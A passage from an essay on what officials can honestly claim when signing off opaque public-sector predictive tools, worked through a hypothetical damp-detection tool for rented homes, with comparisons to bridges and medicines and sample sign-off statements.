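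The damp tool has a similar fault. The tester splits the 40 dangerous homes by whether a tenant had complained, then tests a version that ignores complaints. Both versions flag 100 homes.

| | Current version | Version without complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous homes found, with an earlier complaint (24) | 23 | 13 |
| Dangerous homes found, with no complaint (16) | 2 | 9 |
| **Total found (40)** | **25** | **22** |
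| **Wasted visits** | **75** | **78** |

The current version mostly finds homes where tenants have complained. It misses nearly all the dangerous homes where tenants haven't complained, perhaps because they fear eviction. The other version doesn't rely on complaints. It finds three fewer dangerous homes in total, but that difference could be due to chance.

The tester discovered this without knowing the mechanism, which supports Loi and colleagues' argument. But he had to think of splitting the results by complaints. The engineer could have told him that complaints had a large effect on the score, and he would have known what to test. The head of housing doesn't need to study the mechanism herself, but before signing she should ask somebody independent of the supplier to look for such warning signs.

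Kroll's own example also suggests that somebody has to examine how the system makes decisions. He imagines a lender's model that learns to rate well-dressed borrowers as better credit risks, and says the lender should reject the model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. To reject it for that reason, the lender has to know that the model uses clothing.

Inspection has limits too. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the pneumonia model had linked survival to skin cancer, even an expert might not have known whether this was an error or a discovery. A record of design choices might not help either, because developers cannot record a mistake they have not noticed. The best check then is to try the system on new cases where the approved aim and the suspected shortcut would lead to different results, such as photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass.

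If nobody can inspect a model, a reviewer can limit what it does. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, advises against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every opaque medical tool. A reviewer can also ask for a simpler model. Babic and Cohen accept that such a model may be less accurate, and want policymakers to face that trade-off openly. For the damp tool, this would mean telling the head of housing how many more dangerous homes a simple points list would miss. She would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can follow, which is another value judgement.

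### When approvers would reject the effects

Examining a system's inner workings helps less when the approved rule itself has bad effects. Reviewers knew about the five-year limit in the UK liver score and about Allegheny County's household rule, but they also needed to see how each rule would affect particular people.

Publishing the rule, as Loi and colleagues recommend, gives critics something specific to object to. PSC Support objected to the five-year limit, but the transplant service kept it. The approver should therefore also have to answer serious objections before signing.

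The record that Selbst and Barocas propose would help more directly, because developers would have to predict the effects of each option they considered, including doing nothing. The comparison of the two damp tools is a small example, because the head of housing has to choose between finding more dangerous homes and finding those where tenants stay silent.

Some effects appear only after people respond to a system. Kroll gives the example of a lender that underrates a minority group and tries to correct this by raising every group member's score. If the extra loans go mainly to people who cannot repay them, the group ends up with more defaults. He recommends consulting outsiders, who may foresee effects that developers miss. For example, he thinks activists or journalism scholars were better placed than programmers to predict fake news on social media.

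The best defence of approvers is that nobody foresees every effect of a decision. Politicians pass laws with unexpected consequences and still take responsibility for them. By the same standard, an official can endorse a rule if she knows the effects she could reasonably have discovered and arranges to look for others. This defence fails if nobody checks afterwards, or if the approver could have got the missing figures by asking.

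A system's use can also change after approval. Selbst and Barocas describe a list of the 400 people in Chicago whom a model rated as most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city promised these people more social services when it sought funding for the project, but in the end only targeted them for surveillance. Similarly, COMPAS's designers meant it to identify who would need support after release from prison, but courts later commonly used it to decide whom to detain before trial. An approval that covers only the prediction would allow all of these uses, so approvals should also state what officials may do with the result.

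### When the reviewer cannot refuse

A reviewer might know a system's aim, behaviour and mechanism in detail but have no power to stop it. Her signature would then show that she had read the file, but not that she had agreed to the system.

Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that management processes in private companies can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make decisions look legitimate but do little for the public. A public agency runs the same risk if it collects signatures from people who cannot refuse. Sometimes reviewers have no obvious point at which to refuse a system. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that may bypass the usual tendering process, and who in government has enough leverage to manage the risks.

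More knowledge does not solve this problem. Kroll recognises that a system can remain unaccountable even when the necessary data is available, because the authorities fail to act on it. Loi and colleagues want public debate to lead to better designs, but that requires somebody with the power to order changes. Mulligan and Bamberger's legal argument offers an outside check, since a court can overrule an agency, but Loomis's court challenge failed.

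Loi and colleagues argue for consistency because a system would no longer achieve its goal if people could opt out of unfavourable decisions whenever they wished. This makes a reviewer's power to refuse more important, because if the people affected cannot refuse, somebody who considers their interests should be able to refuse for them.

One reply is that reviewers can have more or less power over a system. In their earlier article, Mulligan and Bamberger recommend "contestable design", meaning systems that show users the value judgements built into them and let people keep revising those judgements. If the city can change the damp tool's threshold and stop it from using complaints, the head of housing can reject the supplier's values and still use the software.

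A reviewer with no power can also help by identifying a fault or recording an objection, but this is advice, and the agency should not present it as endorsement.

### The comparison with bridges and medicines

Officials often approve things they do not understand. Councillors vote for bridges without checking the load calculations, and health ministers fund medicines without knowing the chemistry. Defenders of opaque AI can reasonably ask why it should be treated differently.

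| | Bridge | Medicine | Public-sector predictive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence that it works | Well-tested knowledge of loads and materials | Trials on patients | Often tests on past cases |
| Who bears the risk of an error | Mainly people who use it | Mainly the patient who takes it | Often people who never asked for it |
| Whether they can refuse | Usually | Usually | Seldom |
| Whether it changes after approval | Slowly, through wear | Rarely | It may, whenever the supplier retrains it |

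The comparison does support dividing the work between officials and experts. Engineers judge whether a bridge will stand, while councillors decide where it goes, how much to spend and whose homes to demolish. In the same way, a statistician can check whether the damp tool's scores are accurate, but the head of housing decides how many wasted visits to accept. If a city lets its supplier set the threshold, the supplier is making a decision that belongs to officials.

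Medicine is a better comparison for opaque tools, because trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But the comparison implies a much higher standard of evidence than most of these tools have met. About half of the drugs that reach the final stage of trials before approval fail there, although earlier results were good enough for their developers to continue. Amsterdam's welfare tool similarly looked fair on past applications but disappointed in its pilot. To treat the damp tool like a medicine, the city would have to try it in some districts, compare them with others that kept the old method, and approve the tool only for the use tested.

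Both comparisons fail in an important respect, because nearly everyone agrees that a bridge should not collapse and that a painkiller should relieve pain. People disagree about how many families an agency should investigate to protect one child, and no expert can settle this for them. Errors are also harder to see than a collapsed bridge, because nobody counts the dangerous homes that inspectors never visited unless the city checks some unflagged ones.

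After retraining, the system in use may no longer be the one that was approved. Loi and colleagues would require an agency to announce any retraining of a high-stakes system and to justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

### What a sign-off can truthfully say

The head of housing could not honestly sign a statement that she is "satisfied that the system is fair and works as intended". She has not checked every group of tenants for unfair treatment, and the first version worked differently from what she had intended.

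Suppose she chooses the version without complaints, although its 78 wasted visits for 22 dangerous homes exceed her original limit of three to one. An independent engineer has examined the model for her. She could truthfully write:

> "I had the power to refuse this version of the tool. I approve it only for choosing which rented homes inspectors visit first. I accept about 3.5 wasted visits for each dangerous home found, and I know that it missed 18 of the 40 dangerous homes in our test. I do not understand how it calculates a score, so I have relied on an independent engineer's report for that."

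The reviewer's statement is an endorsement because she accepts a specific trade-off and takes responsibility for it. She also tells the public what she did not examine herself. If the supplier retrains the tool, her approval no longer applies and she has to decide again.

A tenant on the city's advisory panel, who saw only the supplier's description, would have to write something different:

> "I advised the city to test this tool on homes where nobody had complained. I saw no test results and had no power to stop the tool's use, so my signature records my advice and not my approval."

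The city should publish both statements, since residents would not learn from the first alone that a tenant had raised the problem or that the panel had no vote.
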